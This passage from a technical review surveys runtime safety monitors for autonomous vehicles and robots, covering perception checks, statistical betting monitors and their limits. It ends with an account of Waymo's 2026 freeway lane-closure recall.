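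In the second test, a person lay in the car's path. The training data did not include people in this position, so the anomaly monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. The researchers retrained the perception software with the recording and repeated the scene. This time the software recognised the person, and the anomaly monitor raised no alarm.

The repeat shows that the software can learn from a recorded scene, but not that it would recognise somebody lying in a different position. The ordinary driving software also now has to avoid the person without help from the anomaly monitor. The paper doesn't describe how the car responded in the second run.

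Both alarms led to the same emergency stop as before. The researchers say they have not yet validated the switch to the simpler software, so continued driving in a reduced mode is still only a design.

### Stopping at an amber light

When a traffic light turns amber, a car may be too close to stop comfortably but too far away to cross before red. Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, built a monitor for this dilemma. It compares the distance to the stop line, *d*, with two limits:

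- *d*stop, the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely;
- *d*cross, the greatest distance from which it can cross before the amber phase ends.

If the car is at *d*cross or closer when the light changes, it continues. If it is further away than *d*stop, it brakes gently once it reaches that distance. In between, it makes an emergency stop:

G((green before ∧ amber now ∧ *d*cross < *d* < *d*stop) ⇒ X emergency braking)

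G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule makes sense only if *d*stop refers to gentle braking. If the car needed that distance even with its brakes fully applied, it would cross the line in any emergency stop that began closer.

The next table gives illustrative dilemma zones for a car that brakes gently at 4 m/s² after a 0.1-second delay. The amber phase lasts 3 seconds, and the car must travel 20 m beyond the stop line to clear the junction.

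| Speed | *d*cross | *d*stop | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 10 m | 5–10 m |
| 50 km/h | 22 m | 26 m | 22–26 m |
| 70 km/h | 38 m | 49 m | 38–49 m |

A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop within about 13 m if it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, so it can stop from anywhere in its dilemma zone.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the monitor in 100 simulated runs on straight roads, with target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h. The car committed no traffic-light violations. At speeds of up to 13 m/s (47 km/h), the monitor started the response 40 to 65 milliseconds after detecting a signal. This is below the 100 milliseconds they consider acceptable, and at 13 m/s the car covers less than a metre in 65 milliseconds.

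The evidence on the dilemma itself is weaker, because the researchers describe the test scenarios as approaches to a red light and don't say how often the light turned amber while the car was in the dilemma zone.

A second experiment tested whether the monitor could identify the relevant traffic light, with one run at each of 27 distances between 1 and 85 m. The monitor detected every relevant light up to 76 m away and measured the distance to within 0.4 m. But at 25 m and closer, it also treated lights for other lanes or directions as relevant, one or two at first and three or four below 10 m. In the illustrative example, a car at 30 km/h has to decide at 5 to 10 m, where the monitor made the most mistakes.

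The monitor also relies on detecting the change from green to amber. If it misses the change, the rules for crossing and for emergency braking don't apply. Aniculaesei and Elhajji leave this case to future work.

### What graded responses gain and assume

If PLUTO's only possible response had been a safe stop, it would have had to wait in Hamburg until somebody moved the parked car. Instead, the operator could look at the scene and choose a response. This matters because a parked car and a child in the road can set off the same alarm, but the van should drive slowly past the car and wait for the child.

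So far, the choice comes only after the van has stopped, so each false alarm still causes an emergency stop and takes up the operator's time. In the 2025 article, Aniculaesei and colleagues propose that the van could in future switch directly from full to limited autonomy and steer around an obstacle under supervision. This would be particularly useful on fast roads, where stopping immediately may not be safe.

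Graded responses also need a working data link. If the link fails after an emergency stop, the operator can't release the van. If it fails in limited mode, the van loses its supervisor while driving with a smaller safety zone. Even a short delay matters, because at 10 km/h the van covers 1.4 m in half a second, more than the 1 m it left in front of the parked car. The van could check the age of the operator's messages and stop if they arrived too late, but the papers describe no such check.

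The operator also has to pay attention. In their Hamburg paper, Aslam and colleagues criticise another remote monitoring system because human experts may not consistently notice every detail, but their own limited mode relies on an operator in the same way. The control centre is also meant to supervise a whole fleet, so several alarms at once could overload its staff.

Finally, the limited mode must be safe too. It lets the van through a narrow gap by relaxing the safety criterion that stopped it. Lower speed justifies a shorter zone ahead of the van, since the braking distance at 4 m/s² falls from 3.9 m at 20 km/h to 1 m at 10 km/h. Lower speed is a weaker reason for a narrower zone at the sides, because the door of a parked car opens just as far however slowly the van is moving. The papers on PLUTO give neither the width of the smaller zone nor the speed limit in limited mode.

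The 2026 framework relies on its simpler perception software in a similar way. That software has to handle scenes that the AI models were not trained for. For example, it might detect the person lying on the road as an obstacle but fail to classify them as a pedestrian because they don't have the expected shape.

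## Checking assumptions about perception

A monitor can miss a hazard if its measurements are wrong. For example, if the perception software misjudges the distance to a pedestrian, a monitor that uses the same distance raises no alarm. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three of them, the system did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored the person as a result.

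The objection to runtime checks can be set out in four steps:

1. A safety proof concerns real quantities, such as the actual distance to an obstacle.
2. The vehicle has only estimates of these quantities, from sensors and learned software.
3. The monitor uses the same estimates.
4. When an estimate is dangerously wrong, the monitor therefore compares a wrong number with the limit and detects nothing.

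Engineers can address only the third step. A monitor may have other evidence, such as a model of how the vehicle moves, a known starting position or a second sensor. The monitor's value depends on how good that evidence is and on whether the evidence fails in the same conditions as the driving software.

### A confidence for each assumption

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues object in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that earlier monitors rely on the same models of motion and perception that engineers are trying to validate. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar and avoids obstacles. Its perception network was too complex to include in the safety proof, so they assumed that its readings were accurate to within a fixed error. The vehicle cannot confirm that this assumption holds because it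 cannot measure its true distance from the pipeline. They propose estimating the probability that the assumption holds, and call this estimate a confidence.

The assumptions that matter depend on whether the vehicle has detected an obstacle. If it hasn't, the proof needs the assumption that it hasn't missed one. If it has, the proof needs the assumptions that the obstacle is real and that the measured distance is roughly right. The position paper explains this correctly but swaps the assumptions about missed and imaginary obstacles in its formula. A monitor built from the printed formula would disregard missed obstacles whenever the vehicle has detected no obstacle.

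The group then built a simpler version, without obstacles, in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021). The proof now needed two assumptions to both hold. The simplest way to combine their confidences is to multiply them, so if each is 0.9, the confidence in the guarantee is 0.81. This is right if the confidences are accurate and violations of the two assumptions are unrelated. The next table shows what happens if they are related.

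| Violations of the two assumptions | Probability that both hold | Probability that at least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| are unrelated | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| always occur together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| never occur together | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The researchers write that assuming independence is conservative unless the violations share a cause, but the opposite is true when both assumptions must hold. A shared cause then makes the probability that both hold higher than the product of their individual probabilities, so a vehicle that uses the product is too cautious. A shared cause is dangerous when only one of two things has to work, as with redundant sensors. If each sensor has a 10% chance of failing, treating them as independent gives a 1% chance that both fail, when the real chance may be 10%. Murky water, for example, could degrade two sonars at once.

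### Results for the underwater vehicle

In a detailed simulator, the vehicle approached the pipeline and had to turn sharply before it came within 10 m. It counted as safe if it stayed between 10 and 50 m away for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a position and heading from which the proof had succeeded. It used a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions, moves each as the model predicts and gives more weight to those that fit the sensor readings. The other monitor tested whether the last four readings were consistent with the model of the vehicle's motion and sensors.

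The researchers ran 194 simulations. Some began in positions that the proof didn't cover, and every run had a 33% chance of a fin jamming. When an assumption failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so the assumptions were relevant to safety.

In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a monitor gives a safe moment a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The calibration error is the average difference between the monitor's confidence and how often the vehicle was safe.

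| Method | Ranking score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Position monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Consistency monitor alone | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of the two | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The product was hardly better than the position monitor alone. The Bayesian method ranked the moments much better, but it needs data on how the monitors behave together, so engineers can no longer develop each monitor separately.

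Ruchkin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the calibration error of the product. With the largest errors they measured for the two monitors, the limit is at least 0.86, which is too loose to be useful when the measured error is 0.11. Making the product more cautious stopped it from overstating the vehicle's safety but raised the calibration error to 0.31.

The monitors can check the sonar readings only against the model of how the vehicle responds to its controls. A sudden 5 m jump in the readings would not fit this model. If every reading were 5 m too long, however, the readings would still change almost as the model predicts, and the vehicle could come too close to the pipeline without an alarm. The experiments included difficult starting positions and jammed fins but no failures of the perception software, so they tested neither case.

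### The weakest condition on a neural network

If a monitor can determine whether the vehicle will stay safe, it doesn't have to determine whether perception is correct. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves the neural network out of the analysis and calculates which sequences of outputs would keep the rest of the system safe. The paper calls this set the weakest assumption because it permits every sequence that guarantees safety. Requiring every output to be correct would also be safe, but it would rule out many harmless errors.

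The algorithm works as follows:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the vehicle's motion, let the network's output be anything, and mark every safety violation as an error state.
2. Hide all events except the network's outputs, since the monitor will receive nothing else.
3. Work backwards from the error states, and mark every state from which the vehicle can reach an error before the network produces another output.
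4. Group the states that the same sequence of outputs could lead to. If a group contains an error, treat the whole sequence as unsafe.
5. Permit any sequence that the system can never produce, then delete the error states. The remaining state machine is the monitor.

The case study is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the simplest model, the aircraft can be left, centre or right, and can point left, straight or right.

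The monitor allows a wrong estimate if it is harmless. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight, and the network twice places it on the left:

| Decision | Actual position and heading | Network's estimate | Controller's command | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre, straight | left, straight | turn right | no alarm |
| 2 | right, pointing right | left, straight | turn right | alarm |

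The first error moves the aircraft to the right, but it stays on the taxiway. The second error would steer it off the taxiway, so the monitor raises an alarm before the controller can act on the estimate. If the second estimate were "centre, pointing right", the estimated position would still be wrong, but the controller would turn the aircraft left and the monitor would raise no alarm.

This is the best answer to the objection so far, because the guarantee holds however wrong the network's estimates are. The monitor uses the estimates only to work out the controller's commands. It can then, in effect, calculate where each command takes the aircraft from the known starting position and the model of the aircraft's motion, neither of which depends on the network. If a crosswind pushed the aircraft sideways or its tyres slipped, the calculation would be wrong and the guarantee would no longer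 apply.

The monitor is smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft, with 7 states compared with 99. With 101 position intervals instead of 3, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709. Generating this larger monitor took 82 seconds.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. At the error rates they give for one version of TaxiNet, an aircraft that starts in the centre, pointing straight, wrongly turns right at the first decision about 29% of the time. When it does, the next estimate triggers an alarm about 26% of the time. Including errors in the other direction, the chance of an alarm within two decisions is about 8%. That chance approaches 100% as trips get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

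### Correcting an estimate

Later work uses measurements of the network's typical errors instead of allowing for every possible error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies this to an adaptive cruise control that uses a camera to stay in its lane and keep its distance. A second network, trained on data with known true positions, turns each estimate into a range of states the car could be in. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the range. For example, if the camera software reports a gap of 40 m but the true gap could be anything from 28 to 43 m, the car drives as if the gap were 28 m.

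The researchers simulated 45 scenarios, with different roads and weather, in which the original system became unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and the corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to ranges that did not always contain the true state.

Those failures illustrate the regress that the objection leads to. The correction protects the car from errors in perception, but it relies on an assumption about how large those errors can be. The car cannot check that assumption without knowing the true state. The independent evidence dates from before the drive and covers only the kinds of weather and road that experts chose to include.

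### Comparing camera images with reference images

Some conditions are hard to express as a measured quantity. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) defines them by example. An encoder, a neural network trained in advance, turns each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes should have similar embeddings. The engineer supplies reference images, such as pictures of a robot close to an obstacle. The condition counts as true when the distance between the current embedding and the nearest reference image's embedding is below a threshold. The engineer can combine such conditions using the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until".

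In one example, a robot's gripper must not hold an object. Four images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 to the reference images of an empty gripper. Only the fourth distance exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the monitor raises an alarm at that image, in which the gripper has grasped the object.

The researchers propose two ways to set the threshold. One balances missed and false detections. The other limits missed detections using conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs a set of labelled runs. For each run, they take the largest distance at which the condition actually held. With 40 runs and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these distances. There is then at least a 90% probability that the monitor will detect every moment in a new run when the condition holds.

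This guarantee assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the labelled runs. If engineers set the threshold using daytime drives, the guarantee would not cover drives at night.

Kapoor and colleagues tested both thresholds on a simulated robot that steers like a car. For reaching a goal, the conformal threshold raised the share of moments detected when the condition was true from 83% to 93%, but the share of detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. For coming near an obstacle, which matters more for safety, the conformal threshold made almost no difference. The monitor detected 92% of the moments when the condition was true, compared with 94% under the other threshold, and about three in ten detections were wrong with either one.

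The evidence from real robot arms is mixed. On five recorded tasks, the method had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model from 2024. F1 combines missed and false detections, and a perfect monitor scores 1. In a separate test on 15 recordings, the monitor identified the correct order of grasping and releasing every time, but only 16% of its "release" detections were correct, because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. The monitor evidently reported a release in nearly every image, and since every recording contained a grasp followed by a release, it was unlikely to get the order wrong.

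Here the independent evidence is a set of labelled images, but the monitor still depends on the camera. If fog causes the encoder to represent a road with a pedestrian as it would an empty one, the distance will be misleading. Using the same encoder for driving and monitoring would make both more likely to fail together.

A more capable monitor doesn't make up for missing evidence. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors in which an AI model judges whether a car's planned path matches the driving software's stated reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, a large model from Anthropic, scored an F1 of 0.61 when given only the path. A much smaller model that was also given the car's position relative to the lane scored 0.71, and Opus 5.5 with the same information scored 0.82. None of the models received the gap to the vehicle ahead, so they had to guess from the car's own speed whether it was keeping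 its distance.

### A simpler check with known limits

Bansal and colleagues check a neural network with a LiDAR algorithm that doesn't use machine learning. The lowest laser beam hits the road in front of the car, and the algorithm calculates the slope from each measured point to the one above it. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm detects an obstacle. It locates obstacles without identifying them, because the car needs only their location to avoid hitting them. The car brakes if the network misses an obstacle that the algorithm detects and the car could hit that obstacle before stopping.

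The method is simple enough for the researchers to prove how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. This sets it apart from the comparison of camera and LiDAR software on the Clausthal group's model car, where neither source had proved limits. From the detection distance *D*, less a small margin, they calculate a safe speed:

*v* = √((*a* · *L*)² + 2 · *a* · *D*) − *a* · *L*

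Here *a* is the car's deceleration and *L* the computing delay. In their simulation, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a detection distance of about 21 m. The slowest computing times they measured add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s.

When the researchers made the network miss a stationary vehicle, a car below this limit did as well as one that braked from the first moment. They also tested the algorithm on recordings from Waymo cars, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. After inspecting them by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting an obstacle in two, which left no confirmed misses. The result is strong, but the recordings covered only 16 scenes, all in clear weather.

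The guarantee applies to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and only if the laser light returns to the sensor. Fog, dust, rain and transparent surfaces can prevent this. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In the simulated setup, haze would reduce the range from 100 m to 10 m and the safe speed to about 44 km/h, while dense fog would reduce them to 1 m and about 13 km/h. The car must therefore recognise fog, which requires another monitor with its own assumptions.

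### Whether the regress is vicious

Anyone who wants certainty cannot escape the regress. Every monitor relies on something it doesn't check, and adding another monitor only moves the problem.

How much a check reduces risk depends on how often it fails when the driving software fails. Suppose the software misses 100 dangerous obstacles in a million encounters, and a LiDAR check misses 1% of obstacles in clear weather. If the failures are unrelated, both miss about 1 obstacle. If 20 of the 100 misses happen in fog that also blinds the LiDAR, both miss about 21. The check still catches almost four-fifths of the software's misses, but the remaining risk is about 21 times what it would be if the failures were unrelated. Recognising the fog and slowing down would reduce this risk much more than a better algorithm for clear weather.

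It also matters whether each new assumption is easier to check than the last. Nobody can list the conditions under which a large neural network detects every obstacle. Bansal and colleagues replace the assumption that it does with assumptions about minimum obstacle height, braking rate and sensor range, which engineers can measure and a car can partly check while driving. These are simpler to check, so the regress can reasonably stop there. Embeddings rely on a second neural network, and the assumption that it separates dangerous scenes from safe ones is about as hard to check as the original.

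A simpler, differently built check can therefore lower the risk even if it is imperfect. The size of the reduction is hard to estimate because engineers need data on the rare occasions when both systems fail, and 16 clear-weather scenes contain no such cases.

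## Detecting that a probabilistic model no longer fits

A single fast obstacle disproves the delivery robot's assumption about top speed, but assumptions about probabilities are harder to disprove. Suppose a safety analysis assumes that 75% of drivers yield when an autonomous car needs to merge. One driver who doesn't yield doesn't disprove this, since the assumption allows for one refusal in four. Ten refusals in a row would be much stronger evidence against it, because the chance of that would be about one in a million if the assumption were true. More generally, Valentin (2026) points out in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* that even an ideal forecaster is sometimes far off, so engineers have to judge forecasts over many outcomes.

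A monitor that runs a standard statistical test after every encounter, and never stops, will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever the results so far would have a probability below 5% if the assumption were true. Each test then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and ten independent tests produce at least one about 40% of the time. Tests on the same growing set of data overlap, so the risk rises more slowly than this. Researchers have therefore built monitors that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the drive lasts.

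### Scoring the model's predictions

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, judge a model by how well it predicts what happens next. Their monitor repeats four steps:

1. Use the model and the current state to give every possible next state a probability.
2. Observe the next state.
3. Grade the prediction with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the predicted probabilities with the outcome.
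4. Update the average score and an interval around it.

With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the interval contains the true expected average at every step of the run.

The Brier score, one of their scoring rules, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so a lower score is better. If the model predicts a 75% chance of yielding and the driver yields, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. If the driver doesn't yield, it is 1.125. The next table shows the expected average score at different actual rates of yielding.

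| Drivers who really yield | Model that predicts 75% | Model that predicts the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 95% | 0.175 | 0.095 |

The model that predicts a 75% chance of yielding gets a better average score when 95% of drivers yield than when 75% do, because the outcome is easier to predict at 95%. The average score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. Henzinger and colleagues use a differential monitor, which scores two models on the same observations and issues a verdict when the interval for the difference between their average scores no longer includes zero.

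The interval narrows slowly. If half of all drivers yield and the permitted error is 5%, the formula gives a margin of about ±0.43 after 100 encounters, ±0.26 after 200 and ±0.09 after 1,000. The monitor would need just over 200 encounters to distinguish the observed average of 0.625 from the 0.375 expected if the model were right.

With a million possible outcomes, a step took about 260 microseconds on average on an Apple M2 Pro processor, so computing time is not the limiting factor. The researchers tested the differential monitor on eight Markov chains from the benchmark suite of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Markov chains are models in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one, and these eight represent things like communication protocols and dice. When the researchers inverted a model's probabilities, so that rare events became common, the monitor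 identified the altered model as worse after 29 to 78 observations on average. With milder random errors, it produced a result in 28 of 32 comparisons, after 63 to 562 observations. The other four were still undecided after 1,000.

A third version of the monitor lets engineers give some states and transitions more weight than others. For example, they could give a refusal to yield near a school more weight than one in a car park. In a small safety example, this version detected a dangerous mismatch earlier than the unweighted monitor, although its interval narrowed more slowly.

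### Betting against the model

Any single number for how often drivers yield is almost certainly slightly wrong, and with enough data a monitor will detect even a harmless error. Valentin gives an example of forecasts that pass a test with 50 samples but fail it with 500. Engineers can avoid this by specifying a range, such as 65% to 85%, and monitoring whether the real probability falls outside it.

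*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) uses bets to detect that a model no longer fits. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each observation, it stakes all its wealth on a bet that assigns a payoff to every possible outcome. Its wealth is then multiplied by the payoff for the outcome that occurs. A bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every probability distribution the model allows. If the model is right, fair bets don't increase the monitor's wealth on average, so a large gain is evidence against the model.

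The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1 divided by the permitted probability of a false alarm, so the threshold is 100 for a limit of 1%. Suppose the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches 100. If the model is right, its expected wealth is never more than 1, so the chance of ever reaching 100 can't be more than 1 in 100. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds for runs of any length.

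In the paper's example, an agent moves along a line of cells, and the model gives each move a 65% to 85% chance of success. The bet pays 1.1 on success and 0.4 on failure. It is fair because even at 85% the expected payoff is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. But wind is helping the agent, and the real chance of success is 95%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

0.95 · ln 1.1 + 0.05 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045 per step

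Wealth reaches 100 when its logarithm reaches ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which takes about 4.6 / 0.045 ≈ 100 steps. With the 5% limit the researchers use, detection takes about 67 steps.

The expected logarithm of the payoff matters more than the expected payoff. A bet that pays 1.18 on success and nothing on failure is also fair, and its expected payoff is 1.12 at a 95% success rate. But the first failure reduces the wealth to zero, so the monitor can never raise an alarm after that.

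### The price of fewer false alarms

For a merging car, the dangerous error is the opposite one, where drivers yield less often than the model allows. For safety-critical systems, Valentin recommends tests that reject only overconfident predictions, and a betting monitor can do the same by betting only on refusals to yield. The next table shows roughly how many encounters the best fair bet needs to detect this error when the model allows a yielding rate of 65% to 85% and the real rate is lower.

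| Drivers who really yield | 5% false-alarm limit | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 560 | 850 | 1,280 |
| 50% | 64 | 98 | 146 |
| 30% | 12 | 18 | 27 |

Tightening the false-alarm limit from 5% to 0.1% makes false alarms 50 times less likely but only a little more than doubles the detection delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the limit. Detecting smaller errors in the model increases the delay much more. A rate of 60% is a third as far below the range as 50%, and the monitor needs almost nine times as many encounters to detect it.

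These figures are optimistic because choosing the best bet requires knowing the real rate, which the monitor by Kurečka and colleagues has to learn. It runs 300 betting rules side by side and uses their average wealth, so the rules that do best soon dominate the average. An average of fair bets is also fair, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

### Errors that cancel out

Kurečka and colleagues criticise scoring-rule monitors because the score depends on the predicted probabilities but not on which outcomes they belong to. In their example, the wind always blows to the right. Moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%, while the model predicts 75% for both. If the agent moves left and right equally often, 75% of its moves succeed, so the average score is the same as if the model were right.

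The same could happen on the road if 95% of drivers yielded by day and 55% at night. With equal numbers of day and night encounters, a model that always predicted a 75% chance of yielding would have an average Brier score of 0.375, the same as expected if that prediction were correct both day and night. Yet the car would overestimate the chance of a driver yielding every night.

The criticism is fair but applies only to the basic monitor. A weighted monitor could score only the night-time encounters, and a differential monitor could compare the model with one that separates day from night. But both require engineers to suspect beforehand that day and night differ. Henzinger and colleagues also aimed to estimate how well a model predicts, not to test whether every probability is within its range.

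A betting monitor can use additional information, such as the agent's position or the time of day, to place different bets in different situations. When the agent in the example chose to move left 90% of the time, the errors no longer cancelled, and the researchers could compare average delays:

| Monitor | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Reference monitor that knows the real probabilities | 130 |
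| Betting monitor that uses the agent's position | 350 |
| Scoring-rule monitor | 1,200 |
| Monitor that learns every transition separately | 2,100 |

The slowest monitor could in principle detect any mismatch, but it has to learn about the wind again in every cell.

The main experiments covered 925 test cases in 23 environments, 18 of them Markov chains and five grids with wind. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps. In the 148 cases where the model was right, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit. Among the runs in which the reference monitor raised an alarm, the betting monitor missed 5.0%, the scoring-rule monitor 15.8%, and the one that learns every transition separately 21.5%. Henzinger and colleagues designed the scoring-rule monitor for a different task, and the researchers had to adapt it to models with ranges. On the grids, using the agent's position nearly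 doubled the number of runs in which the betting monitor detected the mismatch.

### Testing only what the proof needs

A model can be wrong in ways that don't affect the safety proof. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, therefore bet against a condition used in the proof rather than against the whole model. The proofs they consider rely on a quantity whose expected value falls by at least a given amount at each step. For a robot climbing a hill, the quantity could be the distance to its target. If each step moves the robot 1 cm forward three times out of four and 1 cm back otherwise, the distance falls by half a centimetre per step on average, which proves that the robot will eventually arrive. The proof no longer applies on a slope where the robot slips more often.

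In simulated control systems, with a 5% limit on false alarms, detection was slow. In a model of a heated building, the best of three betting methods needed a median of 732 observations to detect the stronger of two disturbances and 3,043 to detect the weaker one. The other two methods detected neither. When a different controller lost 20% of its control signal, every run ended in an alarm, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations depending on the method. When it lost 5%, the condition was still false at every step, but each method raised an alarm in fewer than half of the 50 runs because the effect was too small to distinguish from random variation.

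### When the change comes late

A model may fit for the first hour of a trip and then stop fitting. While it fits, a betting monitor can lose wealth that it later has to win back. Suppose a monitor always places the bet that multiplies its wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. If the success rate is 85% for the first 1,000 steps, the logarithm of its wealth falls to about −56. If the rate then rises to 95%, the monitor needs more than 1,200 steps to recover its initial wealth. A monitor that learns will bet more cautiously, and Giacobbe and colleagues also keep part of the initial wealth in reserve for fresh bets.

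Another solution is to stop the evidence from falling below zero. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for software that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. After each prediction error *e*, they update a running total:

*S* = max(0, *S* + ln(*g*(*e*) / *f*(*e*)))

Here *f* is the probability density of the error in familiar traffic, and *g* is its density in unfamiliar traffic. The method raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. It adjusts the threshold to the current traffic because errors are normally larger in a busy city centre than on a motorway.

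This method reacts quickly but no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. One will eventually occur, and engineers can only set the average time until it does. In simulations based on three driving datasets, with traffic that switched between easy and difficult phases, the delay was about 11 steps and a false alarm came after about 2,200 steps on average. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the delay is just over a second and a false alarm comes about every four minutes. With half-second steps, the delay is 5.6 seconds and a false alarm comes about every 19 minutes. At either rate, a car that made a safe stop at every alarm would be unusable.

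Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but detection then takes longer. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, show for a related method that this delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time until a false alarm. No threshold can remove the delay entirely, because the full error of a three-second forecast isn't known until three seconds later.

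Both studies used recordings of real traffic, but the researchers created the unfamiliar situations by altering vehicles' paths. In the later study, shifts of about half a metre on average increased the prediction error by almost 150%. Neither study connects the alarm to a response by the car.

### From one trip to a fleet

Monitors of this kind are too slow to prevent an imminent collision. If the model assumes that at least 65% of drivers yield but only half do, the car meets about 49 drivers who don't yield in the 98 encounters before the alarm, compared with about 34 if 65% yielded. It has to avoid hitting each of them, so it still needs a following-distance check, emergency braking and enough room to stop.

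Statistical monitors are better suited to slow changes, such as drivers in a new city who yield less often, or brakes that gradually wear. A car that merges in front of other drivers ten times an hour would need almost ten hours to collect 98 encounters, while a hundred such cars pooling their observations would need about six minutes. The pooled monitor should also account for the city, the weather and the time of day, because averaging could otherwise hide a drop in yielding in one place.

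The alarm doesn't usually require a safe stop, because no particular hazard caused it. The operator could instead lower the assumed yielding rate, make the cars wait for longer gaps, and check whether the proof still holds with the new value. If it doesn't, the operator could withdraw the cars from the affected area.

These uses are still proposals. Henzinger et al. and Kurečka et al. tested their monitors on benchmark models rather than vehicles, and the monitors always knew the exact state. Henzinger et al. assume full observability and leave partial observations to future work. For the merging car, this assumption means that the perception software correctly records whether each driver yielded.

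Perception errors can cause both false alarms and missed ones. Suppose 75% of drivers yield, as the model assumes, but the software records one in five of those who yield as refusing. The recorded rate is then 60%, and even with a 1% limit on false alarms, an ideal betting monitor would raise an alarm after about 850 encounters, although the drivers haven't changed. If only half of drivers yield but the software records 40% of the refusals as yielding, the recorded rate is 70%. That is inside the permitted range, so the records give no evidence of a problem, however long the monitor runs.

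Kurečka and colleagues point out that their theory also covers partial observations if the model predicts the observations. Engineers would then have to include the software's error rates in the model. An alarm could mean that either the drivers or the error rates had changed, and someone would have to examine recordings of the encounters to find out which.

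## Closed freeway lanes: Waymo in 2026

The monitors described so far check assumptions that engineers have written down, such as a top speed for obstacles. Driving on a freeway also depends on conditions so ordinary that a proof may never mention them, like the lane ahead being open to traffic. In 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed.

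### From Phoenix to the June recall

Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. On 11 April, a robotaxi in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more such events occurred on 19 April. A company safety committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

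On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off the adjacent lane and entered an active construction zone. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" where the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, every one with its fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. The recall was a software update, which Waymo could install itself because it owns the cars. Waymo began the updates on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June.

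### October and November

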